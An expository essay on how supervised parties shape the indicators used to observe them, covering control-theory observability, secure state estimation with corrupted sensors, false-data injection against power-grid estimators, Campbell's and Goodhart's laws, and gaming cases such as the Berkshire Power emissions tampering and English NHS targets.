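# Endogenous sensors: when a regulated system shapes the indicators used to observe it

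## What observability assumes about measurements

Regulators, auditors and courts seldom see directly what they oversee. They rely on indicators such as meter readings, statistics, reports and test results. Often the supervised party produces or can influence these indicators, which are then called endogenous sensors. In the 1960s, control theorists worked out when a set of measurements is enough to reveal the hidden state of a machine. Their answer assumes that the machine cannot change how the instruments measure it, which is often untrue of firms and institutions.

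The Berkshire Power Plant, a 252-megawatt gas-fired station in Agawam, Massachusetts, is a clear example. Its permit required it to run a continuous emissions monitoring system (instruments that sample the exhaust and record its pollutants) and to send the data to state and federal regulators every quarter. The rules accounted for instrument error. Staff had to calibrate the instruments against bottled gas of known concentration every day the plant ran, and could adjust them only towards the known value. An outside company tested them once a year.

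In *United States of America v. Berkshire Power Company, LLC* (2016), the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, described how the plant's managers got past both checks. From early 2009, staff acting on a manager's orders kept the nitrogen oxide monitor reading about 0.5 parts per million below the known value, and the oxygen monitor about 0.5 percentage points below. Operators correct a pollutant reading for the air that dilutes it, so a falsely low oxygen figure makes the pollutant level look lower too. In July 2009, just before the annual test, a technician set the instruments back to their true values. They passed the outside company's test, which state officials supervised, and the plant reported the pass to both regulators. The technician then lowered the readings again. The same thing happened in 2010.

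By that time the pollution controls were failing, and even the lowered readings sometimes approached or exceeded the hourly limit. At least once, in May 2010, staff cut the plant's output because the doctored meter would otherwise have shown a violation. Managers then ordered the oxygen reading lowered by a further 0.2 points. To pass the daily calibration, staff removed any adjustment beyond the usual 0.5 points and restored it afterward. The same office's *Western Massachusetts Power Plant Owner and Management Companies Sentenced for Tampering* (2017) reports that the plant's owner and its management company pleaded guilty in 2016, and that their fines and other payments came to over $7 million. Power Magazine's *Air Emissions Tampering Leads to Felony Charges at Power Plant* credits Wood Group, the contractor that ran the plant from day to day, with disclosing the scheme, which no audit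 had uncovered.

### State, output and observer

In *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), the engineer Rudolf Kalman specified exactly what an overseer needs from measurements of a system. He called the system to be controlled the plant, and gave a car, an airplane and a chemical reactor as examples. The state of a plant is the smallest set of numbers needed at a given moment to predict its behaviour from then on. The outputs are the quantities that can be measured directly. An observer is an algorithm that estimates the state from the record of outputs, and a plant is observable if its outputs over time are enough to determine the state.

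The simplest version of the theory is linear and moves in steps:

x(k+1) = Ax(k)

y(k) = Cx(k)

Here x(k) is a list of n numbers, the state at step k. The matrix A turns the state at step k into the state at step k + 1, and the matrix C determines which combinations of state variables the instruments show. Real plants also have inputs, such as fuel or steering, but an observer who knows them can subtract their effect, as Stephen Boyd (2012) explains in *Observability and state estimation*.

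The first reading is y(0) = Cx(0), the second is y(1) = CAx(0), the third is y(2) = CA²x(0), and so on. Each reading gives equations in the same unknown, the starting state x(0). Stacking the matrices C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ gives the observability matrix. By Kalman's rank test, the plant is observable exactly when this matrix has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are linearly independent. Without noise, readings after the first n add no information about x(0), because every higher power of A is a linear combination of the powers up to Aⁿ⁻¹. If the rank is less than n, at least two different starting states produce identical outputs forever, and Boyd concludes that no signal processing can tell them apart.

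### A leak and two meters

Suppose a plant leaks a pollutant into a pond at a constant but unknown rate x1, in tonnes a day, and the pollutant accumulates there as a stock x2:

x1(k+1) = x1(k)

x2(k+1) = x2(k) + x1(k)

The rows of A are (1, 0) and (1, 1). If a gauge on the pond shows the overseer only the stock, then C is (0, 1) and CA is (1, 1). Those rows are independent, so the rank is 2 and the overseer can recover both the stock and the leak. Subtracting one day's reading from the next gives the leak. If the gauge shows 40 tonnes on one day and 43 on the next, the leak is 3 tonnes a day.

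If the overseer moves the meter to the leak itself, C becomes (1, 0) and CA is again (1, 0), so the rank is 1. The meter keeps reading 3 whether the pond holds 40 tonnes or 4,000. The overseer therefore learns less from the meter on the leak, even though it sounds like the more direct instrument. More generally, Gilbert (1963) states that a system that is not observable has modes of behaviour that nobody can ascertain by measuring its available outputs.

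Observability also depends on when measurements are taken. In *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese consider a particle that swings back and forth while an instrument records only its position. If the readings come exactly half a period apart, each one is the previous one with its sign reversed. The velocity can't be determined from them, even though they are accurate and nobody has manipulated them. At a shorter interval, two readings are enough to determine both position and velocity.

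### A reading that the operator can change

All of these results require the overseer to know C. Boyd lists A and C among the quantities known before estimation begins. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) includes the requirement in its definition of a dynamical system, in which every output is a given function of time and state.

Observability assumes that the rule mapping state to reading is fixed in advance and available to the observer, and that the plant does not determine it. The readings themselves must depend on the state, since they would otherwise be worthless. C may even change over time if the schedule is available to the observer.

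Let the operator of the leaking plant add a term d(k) to each reading of the pond gauge:

y(k) = x2(k) + d(k)

Subtracting one reading from the next now gives x1 + d(1) − d(0), so the overseer cannot separate the leak from the tampering. To show a leak of r tonnes a day, the operator can choose d(k) = −(x1 − r)k. The gauge then reads x2(0) + rk, exactly what an untampered gauge would read at a plant that leaked r tonnes a day. If the true leak is 3 tonnes a day and the operator wants to show none, the operator subtracts nothing on the first day, 3 tonnes on the second and 6 on the third. The gauge shows 40 on all three days, and no number of further readings would reveal the leak.

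Some tampering does less damage. A constant d cancels in the subtraction, so the overseer estimates the leak correctly and is wrong only about the stock. At Berkshire the limit applied to the level of the pollutant, so a constant offset served the managers well enough for a while. An overseer who knew the offset could add it back. Tampering causes trouble when the overseer does not know d, or when the rule that sets d gives many different states the same reading, as it would if the operator capped every figure at the legal limit.

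An exercise by Dahleh and colleagues shows that an observer can recover the starting state without knowing what secret inputs act on the plant, provided that those inputs take at least n steps to reach the output. With a single meter, this condition is also necessary. Secret changes to the real leak satisfy it. A change made on day 0 first affects the pond on day 2, after two clean readings, and the daily differences still track the true leak, one day late. A term added to the reading affects the output immediately, which breaks the condition. With one gauge, then, the overseer can follow hidden changes in the leak but cannot undo hidden changes to the gauge. More gauges can help, but an observer can tolerate only a limited number of corrupted ones.

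### Where influence enters

An endogenous sensor, defined exactly, is an indicator whose relation to the true state the observed system partly determines. Changing the reading is the crudest way of determining it. Influence can enter at any of these points:

- Behaviour: the operator diverts the pollutant to a pond without a gauge, and the gauged pond looks better. Campbell's law is the usual name for the tendency of indicators to attract this treatment once decisions hang on them.
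- The relation between indicator and state: a pattern that held in past data shifts when a policy starts to rely on it, as economists know from the Lucas critique.
- The reading: staff alter the instrument or the record, as at Berkshire.
- The choice of what to report or test: the firm runs ten tests and publishes four, or never runs the test that might go badly.
- Access to data: the firm decides which outsiders may look, and at what.
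- The measurer: the people who take the measurements depend on the firm for fees, careers or information.

Several of these leave every published number accurate. Since 2009, English water companies have sampled their own treated wastewater and reported the results to the Environment Agency under a scheme called operator self-monitoring. Ofwat (2019), the industry's economic regulator, reported that Southern Water's internal investigation had found widespread and deliberate measures by employees, including senior managers, to prevent samples from being taken at treatment works. Preventing a sample removes the risk that it will fail. In July 2026 the Environment Agency announced, in *EA commences criminal proceedings against Southern Water*, that four former employees face a charge of conspiracy to defraud. It alleges that they used artificial "no-flow events" to manipulate the tests between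 2012 and 2017; no court has yet ruled on the allegation. The scheme's rules are meant to stop operations staff from influencing which samples are taken, so sampling teams work separately from them and arrive unannounced. But an unannounced visit is of little use if staff can stop the flow, and the agency now requires companies to reschedule any sample for which the sampler finds no flow.

### Why this is different from noise

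Boyd's full model includes a noise term in every reading, and he assumes that the observer can describe the noise statistically or bound its size. Under that assumption, more readings improve the estimate. If each pond gauge reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 tonne, two daily readings give the leak with a standard error of about 1.4 tonnes a day. A straight line fitted through ten daily readings reduces that to 0.11, and thirty readings reduce it to 0.02. But the operator's subtraction of 3 tonnes a day shifts the line's slope by that amount however many readings there are, so a longer record makes the overseer more confident in a wrong estimate.

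Averaging also fails to correct for drift, but drift is unintentional. Strategic influence differs because it responds to the overseer's decisions. Random error does not change when a regulator tightens a limit or schedules an inspection. An ageing meter that reads half a part per million low will also read low on the day of the test, and the test will catch it. The Berkshire error disappeared for the annual test, shrank for the daily calibration, and grew as the pollution controls got worse and emissions came closer to the limit. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Berkshire Power Technician Sentenced for Conspiring to Tamper* (2017) reports that the constant part of the error set off no alarms or warnings. The auditors measured the instruments correctly but were mistaken to treat the result as evidence about the other days of the year, an inference that is sound for noise and drift.

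### Why correction depends on observation

Bad measurements matter because an overseer can correct only what the measurements distinguish. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* proved a version of this in terms of entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits. A controller acting blind can reduce the uncertainty about a system's state by some amount, and each bit that a controller gathers about the state allows at most one further bit of reduction. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) restates the bound for a single control action, where the reduction with feedback is at most the best reduction without it plus the information that the controller shares with the state. If the leak is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3 tonnes a day, learning its size takes two bits, and two readings of a pond gauge that the operator has not manipulated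 supply both. If the operator keeps the gauge flat whatever the leak, the readings supply none. The overseer can then use only measures that need no knowledge of the leak, such as ordering the same containment at every plant, including those that never leaked.

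## How many corrupted sensors an observer can tolerate

An overseer with several gauges can sometimes correct for hidden tampering, which is impossible with only one gauge. Secure state estimation, a branch of control theory, determines when this correction is possible. It assumes that an attacker can corrupt some of the instruments, but only a limited number.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, set out a model that much later work uses. A plant has p sensors, and at step k they show

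y(k) = Cx(k) + e(k)

where e(k) lists the errors that the attacker adds. On at most s sensors these errors can be any numbers at all, and on the rest they are zero. The overseer knows the matrices A and C and the limit s, but not which sensors the attacker controls. That set stays the same throughout, on the reasoning that taking over a sensor takes long compared with estimating the state. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, also assume an attacker who knows the true state, the dynamics and the overseer's method.

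The overseer needs the limit s on the number of corrupted sensors to work out the system's state. Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Sparsity in control problems*. Reading p sensors over T steps gives pT equations, but without the limit the overseer has to solve for pT possible errors as well as the n numbers that describe the state. Each extra reading adds one equation and one unknown, so there are always n more unknowns than equations, no matter how many sensors the overseer reads or for how long.

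### Three meters, one of them corrupted

Suppose three meters measure the same constant quantity, the number of tonnes in a sealed tank, and an attacker controls at most one of them. If two meters show 40 and the third shows 75 or any other number, the tank must hold 40 tonnes, because a different amount would mean that at least two meters were wrong.

If one of the honest meters is missing, the remaining two show 40 and 75, and either could be the corrupted one. The overseer can tell that someone has tampered with a meter, but further readings will not reveal which one, because the attacker can keep the false meter at 75 indefinitely.

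If s of p meters are corrupted, the p − s uncorrupted readings agree, but the attacker can make the s corrupted readings agree on a different value. The uncorrupted group is larger only if p is more than 2s. Five or six meters can therefore tolerate two corrupted ones, and seven can tolerate three.

How the overseer combines the readings also matters. The average of 40, 40 and 75 is about 52, and an attacker can push it anywhere by changing one meter, while the median is 40. For the general case, Fawzi and colleagues propose an estimator that picks the state with the smallest total discrepancy from the readings, which for a single quantity is the median. This estimator may tolerate fewer corrupted sensors than the best possible method, which searches for the smallest set of corrupted sensors that would explain the data. But that search quickly becomes too slow as the number of sensors grows.

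Real meters are noisy, so two untampered ones may show 39.8 and 40.3, and disagreement alone doesn't prove tampering. Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, therefore look for a group of sensors whose readings, over a long enough period, fit the estimate made from those readings. With three meters, the group is a pair. An attacker can still hide small errors in the noise, but the damage is limited. The method matches the accuracy an overseer could guarantee if they knew from the start which sensors to ignore.

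### Removing any 2s sensors

Most plants have several state variables, and different sensors measure different parts of the state. Under the central theorem, which also covers these plants, the overseer can recover the state exactly if and only if the plant still passes the rank test after losing any 2s sensors. Shoukry and Tabuada named this kind of redundancy in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013). A plant is s-sparse observable if it stays observable after losing any s sensors, so the theorem requires 2s-sparse observability.

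To see why the condition is necessary, suppose a plant fails it. Then two different states, a and b, produce the same readings forever on all but 2s sensors. Split those 2s sensors into two groups of s, G and H. If the true state is a, the attacker corrupts G so that it shows what it would in state b. If the true state is b, the attacker corrupts H so that it shows what it would in state a. Either way, G reads as in state b, H reads as in state a, and the remaining sensors fit both. The overseer receives identical data in the two cases, so no method can tell which state is the true one.

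The condition is also sufficient. Suppose two different states could each explain the same data with at most s corrupted sensors. Together, the two explanations involve at most 2s corrupted sensors. The remaining sensors are uncorrupted under both explanations, so both states produce the same readings there. The plant is then not observable from those sensors alone, which contradicts the condition.

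The factor of two arises because the overseer doesn't know which sensors are corrupted. Halder, Reiffers-Masson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robustness to Sparse Adversarial Corruption in Arbitrary Linear Measurements* that an overseer who knew could discard the corrupted readings and work with the rest. The theorem also implies that exact recovery is impossible in general once the attacker controls half the sensors, because removing 2s of them leaves none. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all pairs of A and C tolerate any number of corrupted sensors below half.

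Real plants can be exceptions. Suppose the plant that leaks a constant amount into a pond each day has two gauges on the pond and one meter on the leak, and the attacker controls at most one of the three. On successive days one pond gauge shows 40, 43 and 46 tonnes, the other shows 90, 93 and 96, and the leak meter stays at 3. The plant fails the condition because removing both pond gauges would leave only the leak meter, which doesn't measure the stock. The overseer cannot tell whether the pond started with 40 tonnes or 90. Replacing the leak meter with a third pond gauge would let the overseer determine this, because the readings of any uncorrupted pond gauge are enough to work out both the stock and the leak.

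The overseer does know the leak, since all three instruments show 3 tonnes a day and at least two of them are uncorrupted. Halder and colleagues worked out what an overseer can still determine in such cases, using a model with a single set of readings instead of a record over time. The overseer can be sure of exactly those combinations of state variables that could still be computed if any 2s readings were deleted.

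For the rest of the state, the overseer may have only a list of candidates. Tan and colleagues summarise how long this list can be. If the plant is 2s-sparse observable, the list contains only the true state. If it is only s-sparse observable, the list is finite, as with the pond's 40 or 90 tonnes. With less redundancy, the list can be infinite.

A controller may be able to act safely with only a finite list of candidate states. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which a controller can find actions that are safe for every candidate. If the pond overflowed at 100 tonnes, the overseer would act as though it had started with 90. Choosing the candidate that matches the most sensors would be a mistake, because the attacker may control most of the relevant ones.

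### Errors that fit together

Power grid operators have long checked their meters against one another, and their experience shows how such checks can fail. An operator needs to know the voltage phase angle at each node, because differences between these angles drive the flow of power. Software estimates the angles from power meter readings. Bi and Zhang (2013), in *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks*, describe the usual check. The readings are z = Hθ + noise, where θ lists the angles and H is a known matrix. The software finds the angles that best fit the readings and computes the residual, the overall gap between the actual readings and those the fitted angles imply. A residual above a set threshold triggers an alarm.

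Liu, Ning and Reiter, whose finding Bi and Zhang build on, showed how to defeat this check. The attacker picks any list of shifts c in the angles and adds the error a = Hc to the readings, which become

z + Hc = H(θ + c) + noise

These are exactly the readings of a grid whose angles are θ + c. The estimate shifts by c and the residual does not change, so the alarm is no more likely to sound than before. Bi and Zhang cite an experiment in which such an attack biased a state-of-the-art estimator by more than 50% of the nominal value without triggering an alarm.

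An attacker may need to corrupt only a few meters. Bi and Zhang describe a small grid with four unknown angles and six meters, where one angle affects only two meters. To shift that angle's estimate by c, an attacker subtracts c from one of the two readings and adds 2c to the other. The other four readings fit the false state as well as the true one. By the 2s theorem, this grid cannot tolerate even one corrupted meter, although it has two more meters than the minimum needed to estimate its state.

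Any check that only compares readings with one another misses coordinated errors, because they preserve the expected relations between readings. *Detection of Sensor Attack and Resilient State Estimation* (2018) describes the same failure in nonlinear systems, where an error goes undetected if it equals the difference between the readings of two possible states.

Bi and Zhang propose protecting some meters from the attacker. They prove that this rules out undetectable errors in a given set of angles if and only if those angles are observable from the protected meters alone. Protecting every angle takes at least as many secure meters as there are unknown angles, which can be several hundred in a large grid. A regulator's nearest equivalents to protected meters are audits and outside sensors.

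### Meters that share a source

Even an unsophisticated attacker can produce coordinated errors. If three meters on a tank get their readings from one data feed, anyone who alters the feed produces three matching false readings. For the purposes of the theorem, the three meters count as one. Fawzi and colleagues note that their model covers corrupted communication links as well as corrupted sensors, so accurate meters that share a link have the same problem.

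Counting reports instead of independent sources can reverse an overseer's conclusion. Suppose an overseer has five reports on a plant's emissions. Three come from the firm's own database and give 40 tonnes, and two come from separate outside monitors and give 75. If the overseer assumes five independent sources, at most two of them corrupted, they conclude that the plant emitted 40 tonnes. But a single corrupting influence could alter all three database figures, so the overseer has only three independent sources, the database and the two monitors. If at most one of those is corrupted, the answer is 75. An overseer could make the same mistake by counting several AI reviewers built on one model as independent.

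### When most of the sensors are corrupted

In *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, Wei Liu (2025) recovers the state of a plant even though an attacker controls four of its six sensors. The state consists of four numbers, all of which can be determined from any honest sensor's readings over four steps. Liu therefore computes one candidate state from each sensor. The two honest sensors give the same answer and the four corrupted ones give four different answers, so the matching pair identifies the true state.

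This requires two conditions beyond the usual assumptions of known dynamics, a known s and a fixed set of corrupted sensors. The plant must stay observable after any s + 1 sensors are removed, and the corrupted sensors must not agree on a false state. In the example they were unlikely to agree because the attacker added about 2,000 to one sensor, about 3,000 to another and unrelated oscillations to the other two. If two of them had matched, the overseer would have had two agreeing pairs of sensors and no way to choose between them. If all four had matched, the false state would have had more support than the true one.

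Liu argues that an attacker would find such a match very hard to arrange, because they would need to know the estimator exactly and solve a set of equations. That seems too optimistic, because an attacker who knows the dynamics can simulate the plant from a false starting state and send the readings the corrupted sensors would give in that simulation, as in the power-grid attack. The same simulation defeats Liu's other method, which discards candidates that do not evolve as the dynamics require.

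Liu's work does not overturn the 2s theorem, although Liu calls the older condition conservative. Liu's alternative theorem shows only that the true state is on a list of candidates. Two meters that show 40 and 75 satisfy Liu's condition for one corrupted sensor, but an observer still cannot tell which reading is right. The example does show that uncoordinated errors are much easier to deal with, because correct readings agree while independent false ones differ from each other.

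### From plants to institutions

The lesson about counting sources applies to firms and public bodies. Staff at the Berkshire power plant falsified two monitors on a manager's orders, and more monitors under the same manager would not have helped.

Lies by institutions may also match more often than the errors in Liu's example. Firms that face the same legal limit all have a reason to report a figure just below it, so their false reports can match even if the firms don't conspire.

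Known dynamics are harder to obtain. An overseer who compares several simultaneous measurements of one quantity doesn't need them. But inferring a leak from a pond's level requires knowing how the pond's contents accumulate, and nobody has an equally reliable matrix A for a bank or a hospital. Yan, Markovsky and Lygeros (2025) show in *Secure Data Reconstruction* that a sufficiently rich record of a system's past behaviour can replace the equations. They assume that nobody has tampered with this record, since recovery would otherwise be impossible. A regulator cannot safely assume that if its whole history of a firm comes from the firm itself.

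Institutions are also unlikely to be linear. For nonlinear systems, Chong, Sandberg and Hespanha (2020) prove only a sufficient condition in *A secure state estimation algorithm for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks*. The condition is that more than half the sensors are uncorrupted, and that a reliable estimator exists for the sensors left after removing any group twice the size of the corrupted one.

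The limit s is the hardest assumption to carry over. Yan and colleagues say that in practice one can usually only estimate it, and suggest starting with a low figure and raising it until some explanation fits the data. This method favours the explanation with the fewest corrupted sources, which is the wrong one if a majority has coordinated. When three meters show 40, 40 and 75, a limit of one corrupted meter implies 40 tonnes. A limit of two also allows 75. The overseer cannot tell from the readings which limit is correct, and so has to judge s from other evidence, such as who appoints and pays each source.

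That judgement can also go out of date. A firm that knows its regulator follows the majority of three auditors has a reason to win over two of them. It may do so in different years, but the theory assumes that the corrupted set never changes. A regulator who combines several years of reports should therefore count as corrupted every auditor the firm influenced at any time in those years.

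## Campbell's law: gaming of indicators that decide something

A firm gains by winning over an auditor only if somebody acts on the auditor's report. The American psychologist Donald Campbell generalised this point to statistics. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a paper on how governments evaluate their programmes, he wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and that the indicator will also tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Both statements are now called Campbell's law, but Campbell counted them as two laws, and one can hold without the other.

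### Corrupted figures and distorted work

Police clearance rates, the share of crimes that a force solves, illustrate both. Campbell took the example from the sociologist Jerome Skolnick. Some American police departments came under heavy pressure when their rates were low. Officers left some complaints unrecorded, or recorded them only after solving the crime. The rate rose although the police solved no more crimes. Nobody could easily check, because the police held the only record of complaints.

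The same pressure changed how the courts treated burglars. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to earlier unsolved burglaries, which raised the clearance rate. Confessing to more burglaries got him a better bargain, and Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false.

An indicator can also distort work while remaining accurate. Soviet factories made their heaviest products, such as the largest nails, when planners judged them by the weight of their output, and made the smallest nails when planners counted items instead. An inspector who compared the reported tonnage with the contents of the warehouse would have found nothing wrong. When an employment office rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs, the staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help.

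In a school experiment in Texarkana, the schools paid outside contractors according to how much each pupil's test score rose. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors had taught pupils the answers to questions that were going to be on the final test. The scores no longer showed what pupils knew, and the teaching itself got worse because pupils spent their lessons memorising answers.

Campbell also compared Chicago's vote count with its census. Officials guarded the vote count with elaborate precautions and the census with very few, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right to, because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently hardly any political decision had depended on the census.

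Campbell admitted that this evidence was mostly anecdotal. The cases came to light because something had gone wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate how often indicators fail. The evidence on crime statistics was somewhat firmer. Campbell cited several studies which found that the main effect of President Nixon's crackdown on crime was to corrupt the crime figures, as police under-recorded crimes or moved them to less serious categories. One of these studies later appeared as Seidman and Couzens's *Getting the Crime Rate Down* (1974). Seidman and Couzens rejected researchers' assumption that routine police records would be unaffected by being used as measurements.

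### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart made a similar observation about monetary policy, that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" once somebody relies on it to control events. Campbell's rule is about people who try to improve their figures, while Goodhart's is about a relationship between quantities, which can break down even if everyone reports honestly. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later paraphrase, which *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. The paraphrase is stronger than either original, since Campbell and Goodhart wrote only of pressures and tendencies.

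Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a measure can come apart from the goal it stands for:

- Regressional: choosing the highest scores also selects for lucky errors. Height goes with skill at basketball, but the best players among very tall people are unlikely to be the very tallest.
- Extremal: a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails outside it. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than those its makers designed it for.
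- Causal: the overseer's own action changes the relationship. Someone who builds many windmills where the wind is strong may slow the wind. The Lucas critique concerns a related problem in economic policy.
- Adversarial: somebody with different goals exploits the measure. In colonial Hanoi the French government paid a reward for every rat's tail. Rats without tails soon appeared in the city, presumably because catchers had released them to breed, and some residents set up rat farms, as the neuroscientist Oliver Braganza recounts in the University of Bonn's *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023).

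Manheim and Garrabrant link Campbell's law to the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. An overseer who sees an indicator fail should not assume right away that someone has gamed it. If a ministry rewards the ten hospitals with the best results, those hospitals will probably do worse the next year, because some of their results were partly due to luck.

### How much weight to give an indicator

Gaming usually makes an indicator less informative but not worthless, so the overseer has to decide how much to rely on it. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2021) use a simple model to work out how much reliance is best. One of their examples is a search engine ranking websites.

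Each website has a true quality η and an ability to game γ. The search engine cannot see either. It sees only an indicator x, which it computes from the site's text and other data, and it gives the site a ranking score

y = βx + β₀

where β is the weight on the indicator. The search engine wants y to be as close as possible to η, and its loss is the average of (y − η)².

The website's owner wants a high y, but pushing x above its natural level η costs (x − η)²/(2mγ). The number m describes how easily anyone can manipulate the indicator. Raising x by one more unit brings the owner β in ranking score and costs (x − η)/(mγ). The owner stops where these are equal, which gives

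x = η + mβγ

The overseer's reliance on the indicator therefore determines how much gaming there is. If β is zero, nobody games the indicator and x measures the true quality exactly, but the overseer doesn't use x.

The average amount of gaming does no harm, because the overseer can subtract it from every score through β₀, just as a regulator can correct a gauge with a known offset. The harm comes from differences in γ, because a site with a high x may be very good, or its owner may be very skilled at manipulating search engines.

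In the simplest case, both η and γ are measured from their averages, so that their means are zero. Their variances are 1, they are uncorrelated, m is 1 and β₀ is zero. The error in a site's score is then

y − η = β(η + βγ) − η = (β − 1)η + β²γ

and the average of its square is

loss = (β − 1)² + β⁴

The term (β − 1)² is the cost of underrating real differences in quality, and β⁴ is the cost of rewarding differences in gaming.

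An overseer who studied the indicator before anyone had a reason to game it would find that x equals η, and would take the indicator at face value by setting β = 1. Once owners respond, the loss is 1.00, the same as if the overseer had ignored the indicator and given every site the same score.

A more careful overseer collects new data after the gaming starts and estimates the relationship again. This requires learning the true quality of at least some sites by other means. If owners have responded to a weight β, the best weight for the resulting data is 1/(1 + β²). Starting from 1, the overseer moves to 0.5. Owners then game less and the data improve, so the next estimate is 0.8, which brings more gaming. The estimates after that are 0.61, 0.73 and 0.65, and they eventually settle at about 0.68, where the loss is 0.32.

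The overseer can do better still by announcing a lower weight in advance and keeping to it. The loss is smallest where 2β³ + β − 1 = 0, at a weight of about 0.59, and comes to 0.29. Frankel and Kartik divide the loss into a part that would remain even if the overseer made the best possible linear use of the data, and a part that comes from using the data less well than that:

| Overseer's rule | Weight β | Loss from gamed data | Loss from poor use of the data | Total loss |
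|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the indicator | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Take it at face value | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Re-estimate until the weight settles | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Commit to a lower weight | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

At a weight of 0.68, the overseer is already making the best use of the data, so lowering the weight slightly does almost no harm. It also immediately reduces gaming, which improves the data.

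### Why the lower weight is hard to keep

Once website owners have acted on a weight of 0.59, the data are cleaner, and the best weight for those data is about 0.74. Switching to that weight would cut the overseer's loss that year from 0.29 to 0.26, but owners who expect the switch will game more from the start. If they always expect the overseer to make the best use of the data it receives, the weight ends up at 0.68 and the loss at 0.32. The overseer therefore benefits from the lower weight only if owners believe it will keep that weight, even though doing so leaves useful information unused.

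Competition makes this harder. Suppose many colleges choose students by the same test. If one college gives the test less weight than its rivals do, it makes worse use of the scores and barely reduces test preparation, because students still prepare for the other colleges. Frankel and Kartik suggest that such a market will settle at the re-estimated weight, and that a government could make admissions more accurate by intervening.

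In this example, commitment reduces the loss by only about 9%. It can reduce the loss much more when the worst candidates are the best at gaming, as might be true of online sellers who cut corners on their products and pay for fake reviews. In the most extreme case, re-estimating does barely better than ignoring the indicator, while the best committed weight gives almost perfect accuracy.

The easier an indicator is to manipulate, the less weight an overseer should give it, at least when skill at gaming isn't associated with low quality. An overseer with several indicators should rely more on those that are hard to manipulate. A credit score, for example, might give more weight to the length of a person's credit history and less to how much of their credit they are using now.

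The advice reverses if the overseer values gaming ability enough. A college might value it because students who prepare well for a test may also prepare well for later exams. With m = 1 and no correlation between the two traits, the overseer should set the weight above the re-estimated one if gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what it wants to predict.

Frankel and Kartik assume that agents know the rule. Manheim discusses how an overseer could instead keep the rule secret, vary it at random or choose the indicator after the work is done. These methods make it harder for agents to target the indicator, but secrecy makes people less likely to see the system as fair, and the law sometimes requires transparency.

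### Effort moves to what is measured

In Frankel and Kartik's model, gaming inflates a number and has no other effect. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained how a reward can damage the work itself.

Suppose a teacher spends t1 hours a week on arithmetic drill and t2 hours on teaching pupils to reason, and the test measures only arithmetic. The teacher enjoys the two equally, so the burden of the work, C(t1 + t2), depends only on the total hours. On a flat salary, the teacher would willingly work 40 hours and has no reason to prefer either task, so the school can ask for 20 hours of each.

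The school now pays a bonus based on test results, worth b for each hour of drill. Moving an hour from reasoning to drill earns the teacher b without adding to the total hours, so the teacher moves all the reasoning hours to drill. The teacher also works extra hours, until b only just makes up for the effort of one more. The teacher may end up working 45 hours, all on drill. Test scores rise because the pupils have learned more arithmetic, but nobody has taught them to reason. If the school needs some of both, it would be better off paying no bonus, even though the test measures arithmetic perfectly.

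How strongly an overseer should reward a task therefore depends on how well they can measure the other tasks competing for the same person's time. Few teachers are as indifferent between tasks as the one in this example. Those who care about reasoning will protect some time for it, so the distortion will be smaller. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work so that people whose results are easy to measure have strong incentives and others have a fixed salary.

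### Targets in the English health service

From 2001 the English health department gave each public health care organisation a yearly star rating, a single score based on about 50 kinds of targets. Managers with poor results were more likely to lose their jobs, and the published ratings exposed them to public shame. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examines the effects of this system. The other countries of the United Kingdom were a natural comparison because they did not publish such ratings or tie rewards and sanctions directly to performance.

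Reported waiting times fell "sharply and steadily", as the journalist Nicholas Timmins wrote in a passage the LSE quotes. The target was for patients to spend no more than four hours in emergency departments. The National Audit Office reported in *Improving Emergency Care in England* (2004) that 23% of patients stayed longer than that in 2002, and about 5% in spring 2004.

Some services also gamed their targets. Family doctors were supposed to see patients within 48 hours, and during the 2005 election campaign a voter told Tony Blair, then prime minister, that many practices met this target by refusing to book any appointment further ahead. Ambulance services were supposed to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. The Commission for Health Improvement, then the health service's inspectorate, found evidence that about a third of ambulance services had falsified some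 response times, "correcting" them to come in under the limit although the crews had arrived no sooner.

The multitask problem arose at the Bristol Eye Hospital, which had a waiting-time target for new patients but none for follow-up visits. The hospital met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-ups. A parliamentary committee heard in 2003 that at least 25 patients had lost some of their sight over two years as a result.

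Bevan and Hood compare the English system with Soviet planning, where economists had documented two other kinds of gaming. If planners base next year's target on this year's output, managers have a reason to limit that output. Bevan and Hood quote the saying that a wise director "fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". If planners set the same target for everyone, organisations that already exceed it can let their performance slip. Trying to avoid one of these problems tends to make the other worse.

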